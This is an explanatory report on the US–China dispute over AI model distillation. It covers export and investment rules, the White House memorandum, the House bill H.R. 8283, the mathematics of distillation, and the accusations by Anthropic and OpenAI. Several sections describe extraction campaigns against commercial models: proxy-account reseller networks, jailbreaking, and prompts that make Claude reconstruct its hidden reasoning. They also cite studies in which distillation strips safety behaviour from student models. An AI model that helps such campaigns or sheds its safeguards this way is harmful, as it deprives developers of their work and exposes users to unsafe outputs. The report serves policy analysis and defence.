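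China has since published other rules, mostly about what companies may take out of the country. Regulations in force since 1 June allow national security reviews of overseas investments and transfers, according to China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026). They also bar companies from passing restricted technology abroad through training or staffing arrangements. A startup that tried to move its engineers to Singapore, as Manus did, could now face these rules before any foreign buyer appeared.

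In October China's government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft includes large language models, which had no specific entry in the export-control catalogue when the NDRC stopped the Manus sale. Companies could still export most of the technologies with few restrictions, but they would have to register. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), said the registration duty went beyond traditional technology transfers, and the rules could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals. The consultation ran until 15 November.

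### How the two systems compare

The two governments object to the same investment for opposite reasons. Washington fears that American money and expertise will strengthen Chinese companies whose technology could serve the military or state surveillance. Beijing wants to keep American investors from acquiring stakes in sectors where national security is a priority, according to Bloomberg's sources, and Bloomberg inferred that regulators feared Chinese technology would leak abroad. The Manus case gives some support to both concerns, since Benchmark invested in a team largely in China and Meta then bought the team's technology.

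Each government also defends its own use of a practice it criticises in the other. On 24 October China's Ministry of Commerce urged Washington to drop the Treasury's draft, according to *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026). The ministry called the draft discriminatory and said it stretched the idea of national security too far and went against what the two presidents had agreed. It also reserved the right to take countermeasures. Yet in April the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) had defended the Manus order by arguing that many countries review foreign investment to balance openness with security.

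The American rules are much easier to learn about than the Chinese ones. Investors can read them and comment on drafts, and the Treasury has answered more than 50 frequently asked questions. It is less open about individual cases, as the silence over Benchmark shows. Chinese officials reportedly told companies about the approval requirement in private, so an American fund could learn of it only from the company or the press. Bloomberg's report gives no criteria for approval or deadline for a decision.

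The two countries also differ on appeals. The Treasury does not approve ordinary investments, so there is usually no decision to appeal. An investor can ask for a national-interest exemption to make a banned investment, and American companies can ordinarily challenge a federal penalty in court. In China, a formal security review decision is final. A company that turns down an investor on private advice is in an even weaker position, because it may have no written decision to contest and no agency has acknowledged the requirement.

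### Effects on founders and funds

StepFun is the clearest example of a company giving up an offshore structure. Bloomberg reported in April that StepFun was unwinding its overseas entities and bringing its capital into China while it considered a $500 million share sale in Hong Kong. The work could take months and have significant tax consequences. StepFun was responding both to the approval requirement and to Beijing's restrictions on Hong Kong listings by "red chips", companies registered abroad that hold Chinese businesses. Founders had used that structure for decades to raise foreign capital.

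Moonshot was seeking as much as $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion when the NDRC reportedly gave it the guidance. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that other founders were cancelling plans to move abroad, sell their companies or raise American and European money, but it names none of them and gives no figures.

Some American investors pulled back before either government's restrictions took effect. Sequoia Capital separated from its Chinese arm, now HSG, after years of criticism that Semafor says helped bring about the Biden rules. Investors who stayed sent the Treasury about 100 notifications covering AI and semiconductors in the programme's first 21 months, or roughly five a month. That figure does not measure how much investment the rules prevented, because investors do not report deals they drop.

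Chinese investors can replace some of the lost American money. Manus's October 2026 round was over six times the size of the one Benchmark led, and all the investors AsiaOne names are Chinese firms. But Manus already had a well-known product and a large income. A founder with only a prototype may find American capital harder to replace.

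## What did the White House accuse China of, and what did it order?

In NSTM-4, his 23 April memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies, Michael Kratsios accused foreign organisations "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The memorandum ordered little for such a serious accusation and imposed no penalties.

### The accusation

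According to Kratsios, the organisations used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which hide who is using a service, and jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get around a model's restrictions. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes him as writing that the campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". He based this on information held by the government, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* points out that the public evidence still came from the American companies that had reported the attacks.

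The memorandum does not name any company responsible, according to Defense One (2026). In July, the White House accused Moonshot AI of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3, as Johnson reported in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

"Principally based in China" describes where most of the organisations are, not who directs them. A private startup in Beijing would fit it with or without government backing. Some news reports, including the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), missed this distinction. A House committee report published a week before the memorandum called the conduct "state-adjacent", which suggests closeness to the Chinese state without claiming that officials ordered it.

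Kratsios objected only to some distillation, a technique developers routinely use to make small, cheap models from large ones. His promises to companies concern distillation that is "unauthorized" and "industrial-scale", which may use exactly the same technique but differs in permission and scale. H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on the subject, makes a similar distinction, calling training that follows the model owner's terms a legitimate research method.

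Kratsios also conceded that the copies do not match the originals. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, distillation lets foreign companies release products that perform comparably on selected benchmarks (standard tests) at lower cost. A copy could therefore score well on those benchmarks but do worse at work they do not cover. If it is nearly as good as the original, it can still take customers by being cheaper.

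He wrote that the campaigns "allow those actors to deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", which describes what distillation makes possible but does not claim that any particular developer has done it. He also said that the copiers could undo mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", a complaint more about the political content of a model's answers than about dangerous uses.

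### The four commitments

Kratsios committed the government to:

- share information with American AI companies about attempts at large-scale unauthorised distillation, including the tactics and who is behind them;
- help the companies coordinate their defences with each other;
- work with industry on best practices for detecting distillation campaigns, limiting them and repairing the damage;
- "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable.

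Only the last of these concerns punishment, and it commits the government to no particular measure or deadline.

Trump added to the defensive work in June by signing National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It mainly aims to get the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. It also directs senior officials to work with companies on security measures against the theft, copying or compromise of advanced models. These officials include Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and General Joshua Rudd, the director of the National Security Agency (GovExec, 2026). NSPM-11 thus gave the work to people with intelligence resources that the White House science office lacks. It also covers the data centres where frontier models run.

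By September the government was sharing at least some of what it knew. That month the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation tactics, as Kelley reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

### The case for acting

The American complaint is partly about money. An AI company pays for a lot of failed research before it finds what works. A rival that trains on the finished model's answers avoids much of that cost and can charge less, which leaves the original developer less income to fund its next model. In Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), a sponsor of the bill says it is "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead and that distillation attacks reward stealing over innovation.

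Distillation may also weaken export controls on chips, which are meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. Washington added further limits in November 2026. An earlier Just Security article put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. It attributed the gap partly to America's lead in computing power, citing a Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States about 74% of advanced capacity worldwide. That lead matters less if a Chinese company can learn from a model that an American company has already used its computing power to build. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls.

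Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee on 22 April that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but that several other factors matter at least as much (Toner, 2026). She said Chinese engineers are "genuinely innovative" and that American companies can also lose secrets through hacking and insiders. Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one Chinese laboratory. Stopping distillation would probably slow Chinese companies down, but nobody has shown by how much.

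The military argument is that a few Chinese laboratories copy abilities from American models, then publish their techniques and release open-weight models, from which other Chinese developers learn. The abilities then reach the armed forces through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the military. By then, the models may lack the safeguards that American companies built into the originals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also warns that copying without suitable safety measures increases the risk of misuse.

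Each of these steps is plausible, but *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* names no Chinese military system built on a distilled model. China's armed forces can also download open-weight models made without unauthorised distillation. The military risk is a reason to investigate where copied abilities end up, but a weaker reason for any particular penalty.

### The message to other governments

The State Department's cable of 24 April took the accusation abroad and, unlike the memorandum, named companies. According to Daily AI Bites (2026), a minor news site, its purpose was to warn other governments about the dangers of using models distilled from American ones, and to prepare for possible follow-up. If so, Washington was also asking other countries to be wary of using Chinese models.

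Washington also needs practical help from these governments because some businesses that resell access to American models operate outside both the United States and China, where other governments can investigate or close them but American officials cannot. Just Security argues that Washington should also tell Beijing directly what consequences would follow if distillation continued. It says the State Department reportedly sent China a formal message, though the cable alone did not confirm this.

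### The House bill

H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would turn the memorandum's general promises into duties with deadlines. The details here come from the bill as Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced it, before the House Foreign Affairs Committee amended and approved it.

The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to copy, develop, train or improve another model. The person making the queries must also have done at least one of the following:

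- got round the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographical restrictions;
- used fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- broken terms of use that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs.

Officials may infer someone's purpose from circumstances such as the number of queries, their focus on certain abilities, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development.

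Several duties and powers would follow if the bill became law:

- Within 180 days, the secretary of state would complete an assessment of which foreign organisations had carried out such attacks and which had supplied fraudulent accounts. It would also cover which Chinese or other government bodies had helped, if any, how well detection works, and what the attacks had cost the United States.
- Within 210 days, the commerce secretary would report the findings to Congress and publish advice on defence. Updated reports would follow each year for three years.
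- The State Department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" naming those who had conducted or directed attacks in the past year.
- Also within 210 days, the agencies would hold their Entity List vote on certain attackers and account suppliers, and a majority would decide.
- The president could freeze property, but would not have to.

The vote covers only organisations that officials identify for attacks, or for helping with them, after the initial assessment is complete. A company that copied American models in 2025 and then stopped would appear in the assessment and could face sanctions, but the bill would not require a vote on it. The Commerce Department could still list that company under its existing powers.

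In another respect the bill is very broad, because any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack counts as an "entity of concern", wherever they live. A French startup that trained a model on ChatGPT's answers in breach of OpenAI's terms could end up on the same list as a Chinese laboratory.

The bill was still not law in mid-November 2026, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government to pass it. A record of U.S. House bills lists the full House vote as pending.

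Congress could also pass H.R. 8283 as part of the annual defence bill, a common route for measures that might not get their own vote. The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) describes AI as one of the main subjects of the China proposals in both chambers' versions. The House passed its version 219 to 206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk. But none of the first 262 amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* contains H.R. 8283. Huizenga's and Moolenaar's amendments in that group concern missile technology, construction in the Pacific islands and monitoring devices on railway cars.

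The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions on 6 October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Negotiators could add H.R. 8283 at that stage, but its inclusion in the final bill is not confirmed.

### Why competitors share little information

An organisation that loses its accounts at one AI company can open new ones at another. The companies would catch more of these campaigns if they quickly told each other about suspicious accounts and new techniques. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that the members of the Frontier Model Forum were sharing only limited information on distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed.

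According to Just Security, narrow sharing of security information would probably be lawful. Courts would judge it under the "rule of reason", weighing any harm to competition against the benefits. The outcome depends on the facts of each case, so a cautious company lawyer may advise waiting, which gives the attackers time to move on.

Neither Kratsios's promise to help companies coordinate nor H.R. 8283 solves this. A White House memorandum cannot change antitrust law, and the bill, as introduced, sets up a confidential channel between each company and the Commerce Department but gives companies no protection when they exchange information with one another.

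In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission declared that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress put a protection for it into law the next year. The Law Reform Institute, whose staff member wrote *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation and wants Congress to follow with a legal exemption for narrowly defined AI security risks.

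The Chamber of Commerce said in October that the 2015 law would expire in December 2026 unless Congress extended it. The Chamber supported a section of the House defence bill that would keep the law in force through 2035.

### Objections to the measures

Industry groups worry that H.R. 8283 would burden American cloud companies. If a Chinese AI laboratory went on the Entity List, companies that rent out computing power or provide access to models would have to check whether their customers included the laboratory or its affiliates. Freezing the laboratory's property would have wider effects, on payments, hosting and licences. It could also cause trouble for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, as the maker of Cursor did with one from Moonshot AI.

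Just Security accepts these concerns and replies that officials could license some dealings and give companies time to end others. That would reduce the disruption, but the bill leaves most of the details to the agencies. An American company deciding today whether to build on a Chinese model would have to guess what the agencies will permit.

In Taiwan, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) described concerns about the bill's definition of an attack. A foreign developer could face federal sanctions for breaking terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. Critics want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want officials to publish a summary of the evidence against everyone on the public list, because the government might otherwise rely on AI companies' accusations without checking them independently.

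The bill's supporters can answer that it protects authorised training and that sanctions are optional. Congress would also get an unclassified report. But officials would have to publish the names of those they identified, and the bill as introduced sets no standard of proof for naming them. The critics' narrower definition would still cover the campaigns Kratsios described, which were fraudulent and large-scale.

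It would also help Washington answer Klaassen, who argues in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (2026) that the government cannot defend American companies' training on the world's writing as fair use and then call Chinese training on American models' outputs a malicious attack. Using fake accounts to collect those outputs is a difference, but a developer who only breaks a contract is harder to distinguish from an American company that trains on authors' work without permission.

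Other sceptics doubt that the government will punish anyone. America's responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property have long been disappointing, as Just Security admits. The House committee's April report warned that offenders would keep treating penalties as "a tolerable cost of doing business" if they expected only delay and negotiation.

Just Security replies that optional sanctions give the president bargaining power. He could hold off if a laboratory closed its fraudulent accounts and made commitments that Washington could verify, whereas a law making sanctions automatic would remove that choice. This works only if Chinese companies believe the threat, and Washington's delay in adding companies to the Entity List gave them some reason for doubt. In October, AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) was still urging the administration to use the tools it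 already had.

Even determined enforcement would miss some sales of access to American models. The House report found vendors openly selling accounts for them on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, where the top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions. American sanctions would have little effect on a small seller with no property or suppliers in the United States. Putting a laboratory on the Entity List would restrict what it could buy from America, but other Chinese developers could still download the open-weight models it had already released.

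## How does distillation work, and what can it copy?

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. How much an American company can lose through its API depends on how much of the teacher's ability a student can recover from those outputs.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every possible token. Suppose a sentence begins "The cat sat on the", and only three words can follow. The teacher gives "mat" a probability of 0.7, "sofa" 0.2 and "roof" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training adjusts the student's weights to move its probabilities towards the teacher's.

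Developers usually measure the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines in a form equivalent to this:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

P(x) is the teacher's probability for a word, Q(x) is the student's, and the sum is over all possible words. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. The last column of this table matters later, when the copier has only text.

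| Next word | Teacher, P | Student, Q | P × ln(P/Q) | P × −ln(Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 | 0.4852 |
| sofa | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 | 0.2408 |
| roof | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 | 0.1609 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0851 | 0.8869 |

The student is about 0.085 nats from the teacher (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Training repeats this comparison at each position in a large body of text and adjusts the student's weights slightly each time to reduce the total difference.

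Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They pointed out that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers are informative too. An image classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot, and a student can learn from that difference. To make small probabilities count for more, they divided the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 2 would change teacher probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

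Researchers tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. In another test, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its bias against 3s, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

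### What a copier sees through an API

Commercial API customers normally receive the teacher model's text without the full probabilities. AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the 2015 sense is therefore impossible through an API. Most of what people now call distillation is training on text written by a stronger model.

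According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the copier assigns a probability of 1 to the word the teacher wrote and 0 to all others. Training then becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text.

For each word, the student's loss is −ln of the probability it gave that word. In the example, the loss is 0.693 if the teacher writes "mat", 1.204 for "sofa" and 1.609 for "roof". If the teacher chooses words according to its own probabilities, the average over many samples is about 0.887, the total in the table's last column. This average is called the cross-entropy, and it has two parts:

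0.887 = 0.802 + 0.085

The 0.802 is the teacher's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its word choices are, and training the student cannot change it. The 0.085 is the same KL divergence as before. Lowering the average loss on the teacher's text therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), another textbook, also explains. In principle, a copier with unlimited text is training toward the same student as a developer with full access.

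In practice, the copier's signal is noisier. Each training step changes the student's score for a word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's own. With the full probabilities, the differences for "mat", "sofa" and "roof" are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. If the copier sees only that the teacher wrote "mat", they are +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. If the teacher writes "roof", they are −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8, so the student moves away from the teacher's most likely word. Over many samples the differences average out to the correct values, but a copier rarely sees the same passage continued many times and has to rely on similar passages.

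In *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026), student models that learned from a small teacher's full probabilities reached a given loss in fewer steps than those that learned from plain text. The reduction was largest where the next word was hardest to predict. The plain text was ordinary web writing, not the teacher's, so this is only indirect evidence about copying through an API.

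The teacher's text also combines its decisions with its phrasing. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, found that a small student model performs significantly worse when it learns a frontier model's style along with its decisions about what to click or answer.

### Answers, reasoning traces and grades

The value of an exchange depends on what the copier asks for. A student model can learn far more from a reasoning trace, the working that many models write before they answer, than from a final answer, which for a maths problem may be a single number.

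*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compared fine-tuning a student on complete traces with fine-tuning it on final answers alone. The student, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), scored 74.9% with traces and 6.1% with answers alone on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On MATH, a harder set, the scores were 44.2% and 10.4%. Part of the gap is probably because a student that sees only answers learns to reply without working through the steps. The gap explains why companies hide their models' full reasoning. Rewriting the traces before showing them also worked as a defence, cutting the student's GSM8K score to 13.6%.

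A copier can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes its own answer, the teacher scores it against a rubric, or list of criteria, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. It has the advantage of giving the student feedback on its own mistakes, which may never appear in the teacher's text.

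In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on medical and science questions with five different AI graders and got substantially different results depending on the grader. Averaging the graders' scores did no better than using the best grader alone. Training on these scores requires a grade for every attempt, so using a frontier model as the grader is expensive. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* (2026) that Chinese companies cannot afford to use the strongest American models this way on a large scale.

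A cheaper option is to train a grader on the teacher's answers. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 200,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and trained a second model to tell them apart from the student's. The student then learned to write answers that this model scored highly. The score of a student with 14 billion parameters rose from 50.0 to 52.1 on a test of chat answers, compared with 50.6 after plain fine-tuning. On three other sets of questions, plain fine-tuning helped little and sometimes made the students worse.

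The teacher scored only 51.7 on the chat test. The untrained student scored less than two points below GPT-5-Chat, and the trained student scored above it. These results mainly show that another AI model rated the student's answers about as highly as the teacher's. They cannot show that the student has acquired most of the teacher's abilities.

### The alleged volume in proportion

Anthropic's accusation of February 2026 involved about 16 million exchanges with Claude. If we assume that each contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, uses far more. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, reports that the model's predecessor, V3, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The alleged exchanges would amount to about 0.2% of that.

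This estimate depends heavily on the length of an exchange. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would be plausible for coding agents working through long tasks, and arrives at a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, or 1% to 3% of V3's pretraining set. Some of those tokens might not be useful for training, since copiers filter what they collect.

Fine-tuning takes much less data than pretraining, so it is a better comparison. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune Olmo 3, an American open model. Even the lower estimate of the alleged exchanges is larger than that.

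A small set of examples can matter because the student already knows a great deal from pretraining. Fine-tuning can teach it to apply that knowledge, for example by checking its work or trying another method when the first one fails. *s1* (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini for 1,000 carefully chosen questions. This training, together with a simple way of controlling how long the model reasoned, made it competitive with o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. Random exchanges, in the same number, would probably have taught the model much less.

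Good examples can also get reinforcement learning started. If a student model never solves a problem, it earns no reward and has nothing to learn from. Training it first on worked solutions can raise its success rate enough for it to then improve through its own attempts.

### How much ability transfers

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of conversations and other ChatGPT output. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models had mostly learned to imitate its style. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31.

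Narrow copying was more successful. When the researchers generated 6,000 examples resembling the test questions, the same model scored 27, closing most of the gap. This fits Kratsios's distinction between performing well on selected benchmarks and matching the original model. A company can collect data suited to a particular test, but the improvement may not extend to other work.

DeepSeek's experiments two years later produced much larger gains. The company generated 800,000 samples, most of them with R1, and fine-tuned smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on them. It used no reinforcement learning on the students. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the results were:

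| Model | Training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | the teacher | 79.8% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | fine-tuning on R1's samples | 72.6% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | reinforcement learning, no distillation | 47.0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | fine-tuning on R1's samples | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o | not a reasoning model | 9.3% |

The two 32-billion-parameter models make the most useful comparison because they are the same size. The one that learned from R1 also did better on science and programming tests. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but it trained the students on text alone, so an outsider with that text could have done the same. An outsider using an American API, however, would usually lack the full reasoning traces.

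The smallest student's results also show that distillation can copy some skills better than others. It easily beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics, but learning to reason step by step did not give such a small model the scientific knowledge it lacked. It scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%.

Distillation can also teach a model to act as an agent. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) describes more than 200,000 records of AI agents working on software problems. A student model trained on them solved 61.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, and 36.8% in the harder SWE-bench Pro. The teachers were MiniMax-M2.5 and a Qwen model, both Chinese, so developers elsewhere can also distill Chinese models. According to the paper, students probably inherit their teachers' mistakes too.

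Distillation does not always work this well. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a student model that averaged 15.63% on four mathematics tests, compared with 56.46% for its teacher. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of the teacher's answers raised the student's average by only 1.66 points. Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that teams building fully open models have struggled to get better results by switching to stronger teachers. A developer copying a frontier model through its API still has to do research to find out which data helps.

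*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that for any given teacher, ordinary training beats distillation if the student has enough computing power or data. Distillation is therefore most attractive to companies short of computing power, such as Chinese developers held back by American export controls.

Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). He thinks people have exaggerated the effect of distillation because the biggest gains now come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which trains the student on its own attempts, not another model's text. Zyphra also trains on other models' outputs, so he is defending a practice his company uses, but DeepSeek's results support him. Its R1-Zero model rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning alone, without first training on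 worked examples.

Other models still had some influence on R1-Zero. DeepSeek says that the web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it did not add them on purpose. A model can thus learn from a competitor without anyone querying the competitor's API.

### Traits and safety

Students also pick up habits that nobody meant to copy. In *Imprinting* (2026), researchers distilled students from versions of a Qwen model that they had made more or less willing to accept harm. All three kinds of student improved on a general knowledge test and moved towards their teacher's attitude to harm. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher, and one student hardly changed.

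Distillation can copy even the name a model gives itself. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen model that it was GPT, removed all such names from its outputs, and trained a Google Gemma model on 100,000 of those outputs. The Gemma model then ranked GPT first among its possible identities. A model that gives the wrong name may therefore have learned from text in which that name never appears. But the name alone doesn't identify the teacher, which in this case was Qwen.

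In a surprising form of distillation called "subliminal learning", a teacher model told to love cats writes only sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers sometimes starts to prefer cats. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Earlier researchers also found the effect in OpenAI models, but OpenAI does not disclose whether its fine-tuning service uses LoRA.

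A student model's safety behaviour seems to depend largely on what the copied data contains. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models became less toxic as they were trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to refuse some requests as ChatGPT did. If the data contains only answers to harmless questions, the student has no refusals to imitate.

Jahan and Sun (2025) tested that case in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*. They trained a Llama model on 25,000 harmless answers from Meditron, a medical model, at a cost of about $12. The student gave unsafe replies to 86% of harmful medical requests, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for the Llama model before training. The test had only 50 requests, and the teacher was not very safe itself, so the exact figures mean little. But *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template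 in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) also found, in several families of models, that distillation on harmless tasks made students more useful and more willing to help with harmful requests. Both studies used LoRA, and full fine-tuning might do more or less damage.

DeepSeek's distilled models show a smaller loss of safety. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a distilled R1 model did worse in every safety test than the model it was built on. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), six distilled models averaged 74.00% at recognising risky content, down from 76.17% before distillation. Further safety training then raised their average to 83.12%.

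Kratsios warned about developers who deliberately strip out protections. These experiments suggest that developers can also weaken protections by accident, and that those who want a safe model can repair much of the damage with more training.

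## What evidence did Anthropic and OpenAI give, and what has been found since?

Anthropic and OpenAI provided much of the early public evidence that Chinese companies had trained on text from Claude or ChatGPT. They made their accusations in February 2026, two months before the White House did.

### What Anthropic reported

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with the model, an average of nearly 700 each.

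| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted | Why Anthropic named the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, steering around censored topics | data attached to the queries, which it traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | acting as an agent, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images | data attached to the queries, which matched the public profiles of senior staff |
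| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding as an agent, using and coordinating software tools | data attached to the queries, the servers involved, and timing that fitted MiniMax's public product plans |

MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the alleged exchanges and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%.

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It says the developers bought access from resellers, which run networks of proxy accounts on Anthropic's API and on other companies' cloud platforms. When Anthropic closed an account, the reseller replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' queries with those of unrelated customers.

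A single query is rarely enough to identify someone copying a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that any business customer might write, telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic looks for variations of such a prompt sent tens of thousands of times by hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their queries in matching patterns.

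Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. This gets around a company's decision to hide its model's reasoning traces, because the model being trained can learn from a good explanation even if it isn't the reasoning the original model followed. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's traces too.

Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting data, before it released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary developers also switch to new models quickly, so the move is weak evidence of a collection campaign unless the queries themselves look like one.

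### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

OpenAI had written to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American companies' work, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had begun raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and now said it had found new methods being used to evade its defences.

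According to a Reuters report carried by The News, OpenAI said that people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid where queries came from. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically for distillation. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

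These passages describe OpenAI's evidence without giving volumes, so outsiders can't compare it with the amount of text that training requires, as they can with Anthropic's counts. The letter was also lobbying, and its title refers to "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI".

In written testimony to a select committee hearing on 16 April, Yusuf Mahmood said that Google, Anthropic and xAI, the developer of Grok, had all accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. He cited a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group.

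More detail about Google's models came from the US government in September. In NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the three agencies listed versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had distilled. (CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency.)

### Did the traffic occur, and who sent it?

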